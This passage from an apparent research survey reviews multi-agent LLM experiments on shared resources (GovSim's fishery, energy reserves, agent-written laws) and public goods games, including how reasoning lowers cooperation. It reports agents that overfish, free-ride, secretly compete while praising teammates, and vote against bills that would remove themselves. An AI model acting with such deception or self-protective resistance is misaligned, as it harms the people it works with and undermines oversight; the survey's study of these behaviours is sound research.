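Artificial Leviathan is the hardest case to classify as designed or situational conflict, because it combines real gains from robbery, a prompt that recommends robbery, and a shortage that hardly exists. Ma and colleagues' promotion scenario is closer to situational conflict. Several employees wanted one promotion, and one of them secretly competed with teammates while encouraging them in public, without having been told to be two-faced. But this is one anecdote, and the scenario's author had given the employees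 personalities and goals.

Designers can also instruct agents to keep the peace, for instance by appointing a "Conflict Mediator", as the towns of Emergence World do. When agents are permitted to lie, their deception may come from the designer rather than the model, just as fighting may when agents are given hostile personas.

A few changes to Dai and colleagues' world could separate the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could delete the sentences about self-interest, ethics and robbing when hungry, keep the rules, and give each agent fewer than 2 units of land, so that the average harvest no longer covered a day's food. Any robbery that remained would be a response to hunger. They would also have to vary the name of the action, because an agent that refuses to "rob" a neighbour might well agree to "collect 3 units from plot 7". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models cooperated much less when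 neutral labels replaced the usual ones.

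## The shared fishery in GovSim and later commons simulations

Dai and colleagues' agents robbed each other partly because the prompt recommended robbery. In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), five fishermen run by the same model share a lake, and their conflict of interest comes from sharing it rather than from the prompt. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether agents can look after a *shared resource*, a stock that anyone may draw on and that regrows unless people take too much. Most models of the time emptied the lake almost at once.

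### A lake that doubles every month

The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke privately choose a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the software removes all five catches together. If the requests exceed the stock, it hands out the fish ton by ton at random until none are left. A mayor then reads out what everyone caught, and the five discuss it openly. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the cap of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently.

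A run lasts at most 12 months, though the rules in the prompt mention only "many months". Each fisherman earns $1,000 per ton, and the prompt gives him the goal of optimising his income in the long run.

The *sustainability threshold* is the most the group can take in a month without leaving a smaller stock for the next. If *h* is the stock and *g* the growth factor, it is

*f* = the largest *x* for which *g* × (*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*

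With *g* = 2 this comes to half the stock. From a full lake the group can take 50 tons, or 10 each.

Suppose each of them takes 12 tons a month. In the first month they remove 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. In the second month they remove 60 again, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month they take all 40, and the lake is empty. Each has caught 32 tons on average. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 over the year.

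One careless fisherman can cause a collapse. If Luke takes 12 tons a month and the others take 10, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and then 40, which is less than the 52 tons they want in the fifth month. If Luke instead asked for all 100 tons in the first month while the others asked for 10 each, he would get about 60, half of what he would get by taking 10 tons a month for a year. So a selfish fisherman who expects to stay for a year should hold back if he trusts the others to do the same, but take as much as he can if he expects them to strip the lake.

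The conflict is also mild, because an equal split serves everyone's long-run interest and is easy to think of. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to the fish. Its own simulation, SovSim, gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool.

### Results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen assistant-trained models, now several generations old. Besides the fishery, they used two other scenarios with the same mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. Only five models sustained the resource for the full 12 months in any run. With the other ten, it lasted less than two months on average. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached month 12, with five runs per scenario.

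| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

GPT-4o had the best overall survival rate, 53.3%, but it sustained the lake in every run. GPT-4-turbo also sustained the lake every time, yet its pasture collapsed within about two months in every run, even though the income and the growth rule were the same. An agent greedy for income should be equally greedy in both places. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only fish, whereas a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass. Familiarity with the story is a less likely explanation, since Garrett Hardin's essay on the tragedy of the commons was about a pasture.

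Some of the successful agents were too cautious. Those run on GPT-4o caught about 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120. In a sample conversation between GPT-4 agents, the group has just caught 49 tons, one below the threshold. John worries that they are "cutting it close", and Kate proposes a limit of 40. Leaving the extra fish would give some protection if someone cheated. Otherwise they would go to waste, because the remaining 60 tons would double to 120 and the lake holds only 100. Kate's proposal resembles the needless payments in the disaster game.

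### What conversation changed

Piatti and colleagues next removed the conversation for the four models with the best survival rates. The share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points. Survival time fell by only one month on average, which could be chance, and in the fishery none of the four models did worse without conversation. GPT-4o's fishermen went over the limit in 32% of their catches instead of almost never, but the lake still lasted all year, so lighter catches must have made up for the heavy ones. Conversation mattered more in harder scenarios, such as the river, which lasted 9.2 months under GPT-4o with conversation and 2.4 without.

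The researchers had GPT-4-turbo sort every utterance into categories. Negotiation made up 54%, information 45%, and excuses and punishment 1%. The near-absence of punishment fits the courteous agents of the simulated towns. But these shares don't show how often the agents disagreed, because "negotiation" covers open disagreement as well as persuasion and the search for consensus. The labels are also rough, since a researcher who checked 100 utterances agreed with the model's finer categories 72% of the time. Piatti and colleagues noticed that a fisherman who had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject rather than arguing for a larger share. The fishermen's interests conflicted, but they expressed no disagreement, and only the mayor's report revealed the conflict.

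The researchers also tested the effect of adding a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. Its prompt told it that it just wanted to make money, didn't care whether any fish remained in the future, and was willing to break rules. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. With the newcomer, every fishery run lasted 12 months, but no run in the other scenarios did.

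One conversation from the newcomer experiment helps explain why the fish stock in the lake lasted. After Luke, the newcomer, catches 40 of the month's 80 tons, John gently asks him to consider adjusting his strategy. Luke thanks everyone for the "warm welcome", concedes that he had aimed for immediate returns, and suggests a meeting to draw up a sustainable plan. Restraint does benefit the fishers in the long run, but Luke's persona has no interest in the long run, and his reply sounds more like the model's usual politeness than the character. In Smallville, the same readiness to agree led Isabella to add other people's ideas to her party, and here it probably helped preserve the fish.

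### Greed or miscalculation

The agents may have caused the collapses through greed, knowingly taking more than their share, or through miscalculation, failing to see that their catch would ruin the lake. Piatti and colleagues favour miscalculation, and part of their evidence is a prompt based on *universalization*, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain number of tons, and the software filled in the correct number.

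Average survival rose by four months and each agent's total catch by 29 tons. Claude 3 Haiku's fishermen, who had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, now kept fish in it for all 12 months. GPT-4o's fishermen, who had been too cautious, raised their catch from 71 tons to 117. The sentence corrected both overfishing and excessive caution, as we would expect if the agents had been unsure how much to catch.

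However, the sentence both raises a moral question and gives the answer to the calculation. An agent that reads "10 tons" can take 10 without thinking about everybody else. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the question and the number separately. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with greed, because the sentence describes only what happens if *everyone* exceeds the limit. A greedy agent could accept it and still take 20 tons, hoping that the others would hold back.

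The other evidence comes from four tests that each model took outside the simulation, with 150 problems per test:

- working out next month's stock from everyone's catch;
- choosing a catch with no group to consult;
- calculating the threshold when told that everyone catches the same amount;
- calculating it without being told that.

Across the models, scores on these tests explained 69%, 92%, 76% and 82% of the variation in survival time. The 92% is for choosing a catch alone, which is almost exactly what an agent does in the first month, so it is less informative than the results for the two threshold tests. But larger models do better at most things, so some other ability that comes with size could explain their longer survival.

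Bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain Llama-3-70B's overfishing. In the fishing version, it calculated the threshold correctly every time when told that catches were equal, and 76% of the time when not told. Yet it chose a sustainable catch in only 4% of cases, and its fishermen emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The model could probably do the calculation but didn't unless asked. Three models in the disaster game showed the same pattern. When the limit was in their memories, Llama-3-70B's fishermen sustained the lake in every run, though its shepherds still lost the pasture in the first month.

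Distrust is another possible cause. The fishermen make their first catch before anyone has spoken, and an agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to take fish before they do. Simulating a lake with a single fisherman would help to settle this, because he would have nobody to exploit or fear. If he still emptied the lake, bad planning would have to be the cause.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence against greed as the explanation for overfishing. It includes a version of the game in which five agents share a house and must clear away trash before the house becomes unlivable. Clearing trash leaves an agent worse off, and the mathematics is the same as for the lake. Of the eleven models run in both versions, three sustained the lake, but nine kept the house livable for at least 11 months on average. Selfish agents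 should have left the trash to the others. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. The agents in the house also discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which the fishing agents never did. The trash story may therefore have prompted a cooperative habit that the fishing story did not, much as the words "cooperate" and "defect" did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

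### Copies that share a mistake

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery with most of the original models and confirmed which ones succeed and which fail, though with only three runs per model. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock in every run. With GPT-4o-mini, the fishery collapsed in the first month of every run, after each of the five agents caught exactly 20 tons.

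Twenty tons is 100 divided by five, so each agent probably calculated an equal share of all the fish without accounting for the half that had to stay in the lake. Together, their catches left no fish. When the researchers added the sentence with the correct limit, all five agents caught exactly 10 tons every month.

Copies of a model are especially likely to make identical choices in GovSim. In the first month their prompts are nearly the same except for the names, and GovSim sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always writes its likeliest answer. (They don't always coincide. The smallest Qwen model's agents had very unequal catches.)

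Identical mistakes are worse than varied ones. Suppose each of five fishermen aims for 10 tons a month but tosses a coin and takes 12 for heads or 8 for tails. The group takes 60 tons only if all five coins land heads, which happens on average once in 32 months. If one coin decides for everybody, the group takes 60 tons half the time. If they all take 12 tons every month, the lake is empty by the third month.

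None of these experiments directly tests how this affects conversation, so what follows is an inference. Copies that share a mistake can agree with each other and still overfish. Suppose Kate proposes a limit of 12 tons, and all five agents run on a model that wrongly treats 12 as safe. The other four will find her proposal sensible and keep to it, and the transcript will show only cooperation until the fish run out. Positivity bias could make this worse, since an agent with doubts might praise the plan anyway.

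One result from Piatti and colleagues' experiment without conversation fits this. Qwen-110B's shepherds exceeded the sustainable limit in 57% of their decisions when they could talk and in 25% when they couldn't, and their pasture lasted 3.2 months with talk and 4.4 without. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs. For most of the other models, talk reduced overuse.

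If shared mistakes are the problem, an agent that doesn't share them should help. Curvo and colleagues tested this by mixing DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini agents. With four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the fishery lasted the year in every run. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, it lasted the year in one of three runs. When most of the agents were GPT-4o-mini, it collapsed almost immediately. In one of the mixed groups, John, a DeepSeek agent, pointed out that Luke had caught more than the others and suggested 10 tons each. Luke, a GPT-4o-mini agent, agreed at once, provided that everyone else did the same.

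Luke also said he had taken 20 tons because he thought it might help him "get ahead", but he may have made up this greedy-sounding motive afterwards. GPT-4o-mini agents take 20 tons in their own societies too, where everyone does it and nobody gets ahead. The rescue depended on which model the rescuers ran on. With four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the fish lasted only 3.7 months on average, although GPT-4-turbo agents never deplete the lake when playing with their own copies.

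*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how assigned relationships between agents affect GovSim teams. It uses a single model per team so that differences in ability alone can't produce leaders or exploiters. This is a good reason to use one model, but it also means that when the model makes a mistake, none of the agents is likely to notice.

### Norms and elected leaders

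GovSim's agents know how the lake works, but those in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) aren't told how effort turns into fish or fish into income. In each round the agents decide how hard to fish, may pay to punish somebody, learn how others have fared, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. Each agent starts with an altruistic or a selfish motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". A run ends when the fish run out, when an agent starves, or after 50 rounds, so fishing too little can end a run early, as can fishing too much.

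When fish grew back quickly, societies of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached round 50. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies lasted about 30 rounds whichever motto they started with, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to a more conservative or altruistic bias in those models. Some societies of smaller models that started out altruistic fished too little and starved. In GovSim, by contrast, GPT-4o's fishermen lost only some income by being too cautious.

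At the end of each run, the researchers measured how similar the agents' norms were. Claude Sonnet 4's agents held very similar norms and the Llama models' agents held the least similar ones. The choice of model mattered much more than the starting motto. Similar norms did not guarantee survival, however. GPT-4o-mini's agents held more uniform norms than GPT-4o's, yet when fish grew back slowly, GPT-4o-mini was among the smaller models whose societies collapsed early. (Most differences between models under those conditions were too small to be statistically significant.)

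Voting itself seems to help societies last longer. Societies that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from their peers lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Societies with selfish mottos that could vote but not watch their peers lasted 38 rounds. Watching successful peers can spread overfishing, since the agent doing best this month may be the one that just took too much.

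*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elected leaders to the shared fishery. Eight agents fish a lake whose growth factor varies at random between 1 and 3. In each of six rounds, four candidates write policies and the group elects one, but every agent still chooses its own catch in private. The candidates' personas range from altruistic to competitive, while the voters' personas are neutral. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4% more.

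Without a leader, eight GPT-4o agents caused the fishery to collapse in every run, after 1.9 rounds on average. The same model had never caused a collapse in GovSim's fishery, so its earlier success evidently depended on the smaller group, the predictable growth of the fish stock, or both. Elected leaders raised survival to 4.5 rounds. Some of that gain may come from the personas, because altruistic and prosocial candidates fish lightly whether or not they win. But the fishery lasted 5.8 rounds under a single permanent leader who cared about the group, and only 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader.

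The voters consistently preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes. Yet the same neutral agents overfished when they had no leader. They could recognise a good plan but didn't come up with one themselves, much as Llama-3-70B could do the arithmetic but didn't use it. Politeness could also explain the votes, because agents give up nothing by voting for restraint until it is time to fish.

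Some members of surviving groups also free-rode, benefiting from what others contributed while contributing little or nothing. In groups with one candidate of each type, GPT-4o's competitive candidates took 11.5 units a round, while the altruistic and prosocial ones took about 4.7.

### Scarcity without conversation

The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cannot communicate, so elections and discussion cannot help them. Four copies of a model each run a household that produces and uses electricity. They share an energy reserve but cannot see each other's withdrawals. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce what the whole group has later, but no instruction to protect the reserve.

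If *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* its capacity and *r* its rate of regrowth, the reserve gains *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*) each round. That gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. The capacity is 60 kilowatt-hours and the reserve starts at 30. Together the households need 11 kilowatt-hours more than they produce each round. The researchers changed only *r*. With *r* = 0.917, a half-full reserve gains 13.75 a round, which more than covers the shortfall, but with *r* = 0.611 it gains only 9.17.

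When the gain covered the agents' need, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve at or very near half full. Under the worst shortage, 29 of 30 groups emptied it before their 24 rounds ended. The prompt was the same throughout, so this is good evidence for the explanation that agents avoid conflict when they have nothing to fight over.

The missing 1.83 kilowatt-hours came to less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, out of a nightly demand of 10. In the first 12 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini's requests averaged 4% more than the reserve's greatest possible gain, but its groups emptied the reserve in all ten runs. As with the fishermen who took 12 tons, a slight excess was enough to exhaust the resource because everyone repeated it.

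Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what ideal decision-makers would have done. A planner acting for the whole group would have preserved the reserve. So would four selfish households, if they were patient enough to value each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, the selfish households drained it, a result very close to that of Grok-4.3's groups. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion.

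The researchers don't conclude that the models were impatient. Weak planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows, and failure to coordinate would all look the same from outside. Asking the models to reason harder cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, but did not help the other two. If all three had simply been careless with the arithmetic, more reasoning should have helped all of them. (In one-shot contribution games, where no later round punishes a selfish choice, reasoning can even make agents less cooperative.)

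### Laws that agents write and run

Elected leaders can only recommend a catch, whereas the agents in GovSim-SelfGovern (Rehm 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*) write binding laws as short Python programs. A checker tests each proposal on a copy of the world and shows the voters what it would do. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round. A law can cap catches, fine overfishers, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, and one that falls short and has no savings left drops out for good.

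Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with one model per society. In the easy version, a full lake yields 50 units a round and the group needs only 35. Even so, only 52.5% of societies without laws got through 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75.0% of societies with laws. The gain is suggestive, but it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

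In the hardest version, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. Laws barely helped, and only one society in 40 avoided starvation. Across all versions, laws to expel a named member, the obvious remedy here, were the second most common kind of proposal, but voters passed only 1.6% of them. Usually nobody was expelled, and most of the agents starved.

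The wording of the ballot changed the votes a great deal. Rehm put one law that expelled a member to agents from all eight models in two forms. When the law took effect at once, the preview named the victim, and 8% of the votes were in favour. When the expulsion waited for a future crisis, the preview showed no effects, and 55% were in favour. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them understood the law well enough to describe the expulsion in their own words. They seem to have objected more to a named victim on the ballot than to the expulsion itself. This fits a habit of avoiding visible unkindness better than a settled concern for the members, since the delay should have mattered much less if that concern had driven the votes.

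Agents also protected themselves. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for a bill they had written when the preview named them for removal than when it named someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents approved their own bills 85% of the time when a peer would be removed and 3% when they would be removed themselves. But one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so their self-interest was hardly stable either.

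The agents' reluctance to expel members explains only part of the starvation. When Rehm let one agent pass laws without a vote, every expulsion bill passed, but only 15% of societies avoided starvation in the hardest version. Letting the agents reason at length raised the figure to 27.5%, and all eleven successful societies had lost members. Starting with a treasury of 100 units also produced 27.5%, but the agents almost stopped proposing expulsions and voted to share out the savings, and ten of the eleven successful societies kept all five members.

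## Public goods games and the effect of reasoning

A selfish fisherman in GovSim has some reason to hold back, because he will want fish next month too. A public goods game played once removes that reason. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, the pot grows by a fixed factor, and everyone receives an equal share, including players who put in nothing. Free-riding is the best choice for each player, but it leaves the group poorer. The arithmetic is also much simpler than in GovSim, so miscalculation is a less likely explanation for the models' behavior.

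### A round with four players

Suppose each of *N* players starts with *e* points, player *i* contributes *cᵢ* of them, and the pot grows by a factor α. Player *i* ends the round with

payoff = (*e* − *cᵢ*) + α × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_N) / *N*

Each point a player contributes returns α/*N* points to that player and α points to the group as a whole. If α is between 1 and *N*, every contribution is a net gain for the group but a net loss for the contributor.

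Take Tom, Ines and two other bakers, with 100 points each and a pot that doubles (α = 2). To keep things simple, each must contribute everything or nothing. Tom's payoff depends on how many of the other three contribute:

| Others who contribute | Tom contributes | Tom keeps his points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, Tom earns 50 more by keeping his points. But if all four reason this way, they end with 100 each when they could have had 200. If the same four play again, Tom also has to consider that the others may stop giving once he does.

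### GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a public goods game. The model contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but far less often when it had to write out reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came within five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials.

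In a second test, GPT-4o answered and then was told to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. Contributions fell by 57.7%. This is weaker evidence, because a request to reconsider implies that the first answer was wrong, and a sycophantic model may change its answer for that reason alone.

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, each with one reasoning model. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

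| Without / with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the effect varied widely. Only the Claude pair is clearly the same model with reasoning off and on, and it showed almost no effect. The models in the other pairs may differ in more than reasoning, because developers trained o1 and R1 further. Unlike the other models that answered directly, DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed.

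In a game where one participant takes points from another, the model can give up a few of its own points to punish the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. So o1 gave less and also punished less, but the reasoning models didn't become hostile. In a simulated town, this behavior would look like indifference and leave little trace in the dialogue.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 agents into groups of four, in every combination of the two models, for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that a group gains if every agent always contributes. Groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started with a contribution rate of 95% and o1 with 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, and the overall rate settled below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups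 with more o1 agents earned less.

GPT-4o's generosity therefore had a condition attached, that the others were generous too, which the groups of four GPT-4o agents could hardly have revealed.

### Groups that could punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent chose an institution with sanctions or one without, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to that institution's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning institution got 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. One token bought either a reward worth 1 to the recipient or a punishment that cost the recipient 3. If nobody spent these extra tokens, each member earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

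Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. They ran two of the models only once each because of cost.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
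| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The four older chat models never free-rode. This is surprising for DeepSeek-V3, which contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's single-shot trials. Repetition and the possibility of sanctions evidently affect its behavior. The o3-mini agents at low and medium reasoning effort mostly stuck to a fixed, middling contribution.

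Every agent, including the chat models, was prompted to write its reasoning along with its contribution. GPT-4o did so for 15 rounds and never free-rode. Writing a short justification evidently doesn't stop it from cooperating, at least in a game where cooperation can benefit the agent later.

Human players in the experiment that inspired this one punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o did not punish at all. A reward takes one token from the giver and gives one to the recipient, so agents who reward each other equally finish where they started. The models' tendency to reward rather than punish fits the rarity of punishment in the fishermen's conversations.

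Llama's generosity looks like a rule. Its average contribution was 18.7 when the pot grew by a factor of 1.2 and 18.8 when it grew by 2.5. But o1-mini's behaviour doesn't look like careful calculation either. It free-rode in 76% of its decisions at 1.2 and 90% at 2.5, when contributing had become less costly. (These variations had one run each.)

### Newer models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models defect in single-shot dilemmas whether or not they are reasoning models. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in four games including a three-player public goods game. Every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other games but free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions.

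If this holds generally, newer models no longer have a generous first response for reasoning to remove. But the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests, because Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points and prompted all but one to reason step by step, including those not built for it. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, which answered directly.

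Agents given the same selfish instruction cooperated once the rules rewarded cooperation. Without such rules, they achieved 7% of the possible gains from cooperating. They achieved 80% when they could sign contracts obliging players to pay each other depending on what they did, about 70% when they could delegate their choice to a mediator, and about 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner. The agents said they cooperated mostly out of self-interest.

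Models differ much more in longer games where the prompt sets no goal. Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games, with random letters as the names of the options, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability. Cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

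Reasoning made little difference for the two models Affonso ran with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with reasoning switched on.

Models with similar totals may be cooperating for different reasons, as the last round shows. Every agent knew the game had ten rounds, so nobody could retaliate after the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54% of choices through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of its round-ten choices. Affonso suggests that cooperation is an end in itself for Claude, but adds that the model may just not apply the logic of a final round. The comparison between the two extremes, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, is also rough, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against scripted strategies, once each,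 while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models.

### Paying by habit

In Huynh and colleagues' disaster game, most models paid an equal share, about 20 of their 40 units, however small the risk. The researchers also placed single agents among five scripted partners. In some games the partners never paid, which put the target of 120 units out of reach. In others they always paid the maximum, which made the agent's money unnecessary. The best reply in both cases is to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. The agents played 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all of those the best reply was the equal share they tended to pay anyway.

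An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted might sensibly contribute for a while to learn how they behave. This reason no longer applies once the pot has reached the target or can no longer reach it. After that point, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing more. Qwen3-235B contributed another 12.1 units per game with partners who never contributed, and Grok 4.20 another 11.1.

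The agents reacted to their partners in simple ways and hardly at all to the level of risk. For every model except Grok, the partners' behavior explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments in games with scripted partners who always paid the same amount, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. When GPT-5.6 Luna played with five overpaying Grok agents, it cut its payment to 10.5 units.

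In public goods experiments, people typically start by giving about half their money and give less each round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had the Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, play such a game, and their contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Telling the models which round was the last made no difference. Base versions gave less at the start than instruction-tuned ones, so here assistant training seems to have raised giving, the opposite of its effect in *Coopshift*. A fixed habit of giving is common among models but not universal. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a three-player game with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, agents gave more when the pot grew faster and less as the ten rounds went on.

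### Hundreds of agents

Calling a model at every move becomes expensive in large groups, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had each model write its strategy in words and then translate it into a short program. The prompts asked for a collective attitude (or a synonym such as "altruistic") for half the strategies and a selfish attitude for the other half. Programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini then played in groups of up to 256. Each program's only information was how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

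Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users who compare earnings and tend to copy the model and attitude of a user who earned more. In a public goods game with groups of 4, 40% of users ended up with collective programs, and welfare reached 65% of its possible range. With groups of 64, only 11% of users ended up with collective programs, and welfare reached only 4% of its range. Games with a shared resource and a shared disaster also went much worse in the larger groups.

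The payoff formula accounts for part of this. The pot doubles regardless of group size, so a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of 4 and about 3% in a group of 64. Some small groups also consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these earn enough that other users copy them.

Willis and colleagues asked the models for selfish programs, so their experiment shows which instruction spreads among users who copy success, not what models do unprompted. The models interpreted the instruction differently. Groups of only Gemini's selfish programs still did well in the public goods game, while groups of only GPT-5.4 Mini's came close to the worst possible result.

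Huynh and colleagues ran a similar contest between models and found that a larger population could favour cooperation. With six agents, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under imitation, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. With 30 agents, at moderate and high risk, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly the equal share.

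The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each game and enlarged the population around them, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the game itself. Within one game, whoever contributes less always earns more than the others. Comparing many small games also shows what players lose by belonging to a group that fails.

### Is generosity a reflex that thought removes?

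Li and Shirado took their title from a study in which people who decided faster gave more. They suggest that models give spontaneously because training with human raters favours considerate answers, and that models act greedily when they reason because reasoning methods come partly from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments test neither explanation, and the one about poker is a guess.

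The word "greed" may also be too strong. People contribute an average of 37.7% of their money in public goods games, according to a figure Affonso cites. After 15 reasoning steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials, which is roughly as generous as people are, so the 96% rate was the unusual one.

One objection is that the prompts encourage players to maximise their earnings. They describe games, points and earnings, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked agents to reason about the "best strategy". In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's own list of steps ended with ensuring self-interest, though it hadn't been asked to include that. But GPT-4o contributed everything when it answered the same description of the game immediately, so the wording alone can't explain the fall in contributions. The reasoning steps probably let the wording take effect. A prompt that asked for the highest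 group total would help test this. If contributions then held up or rose with more reasoning, the steps would be strengthening whatever goal the model finds in the prompt rather than making it greedy.

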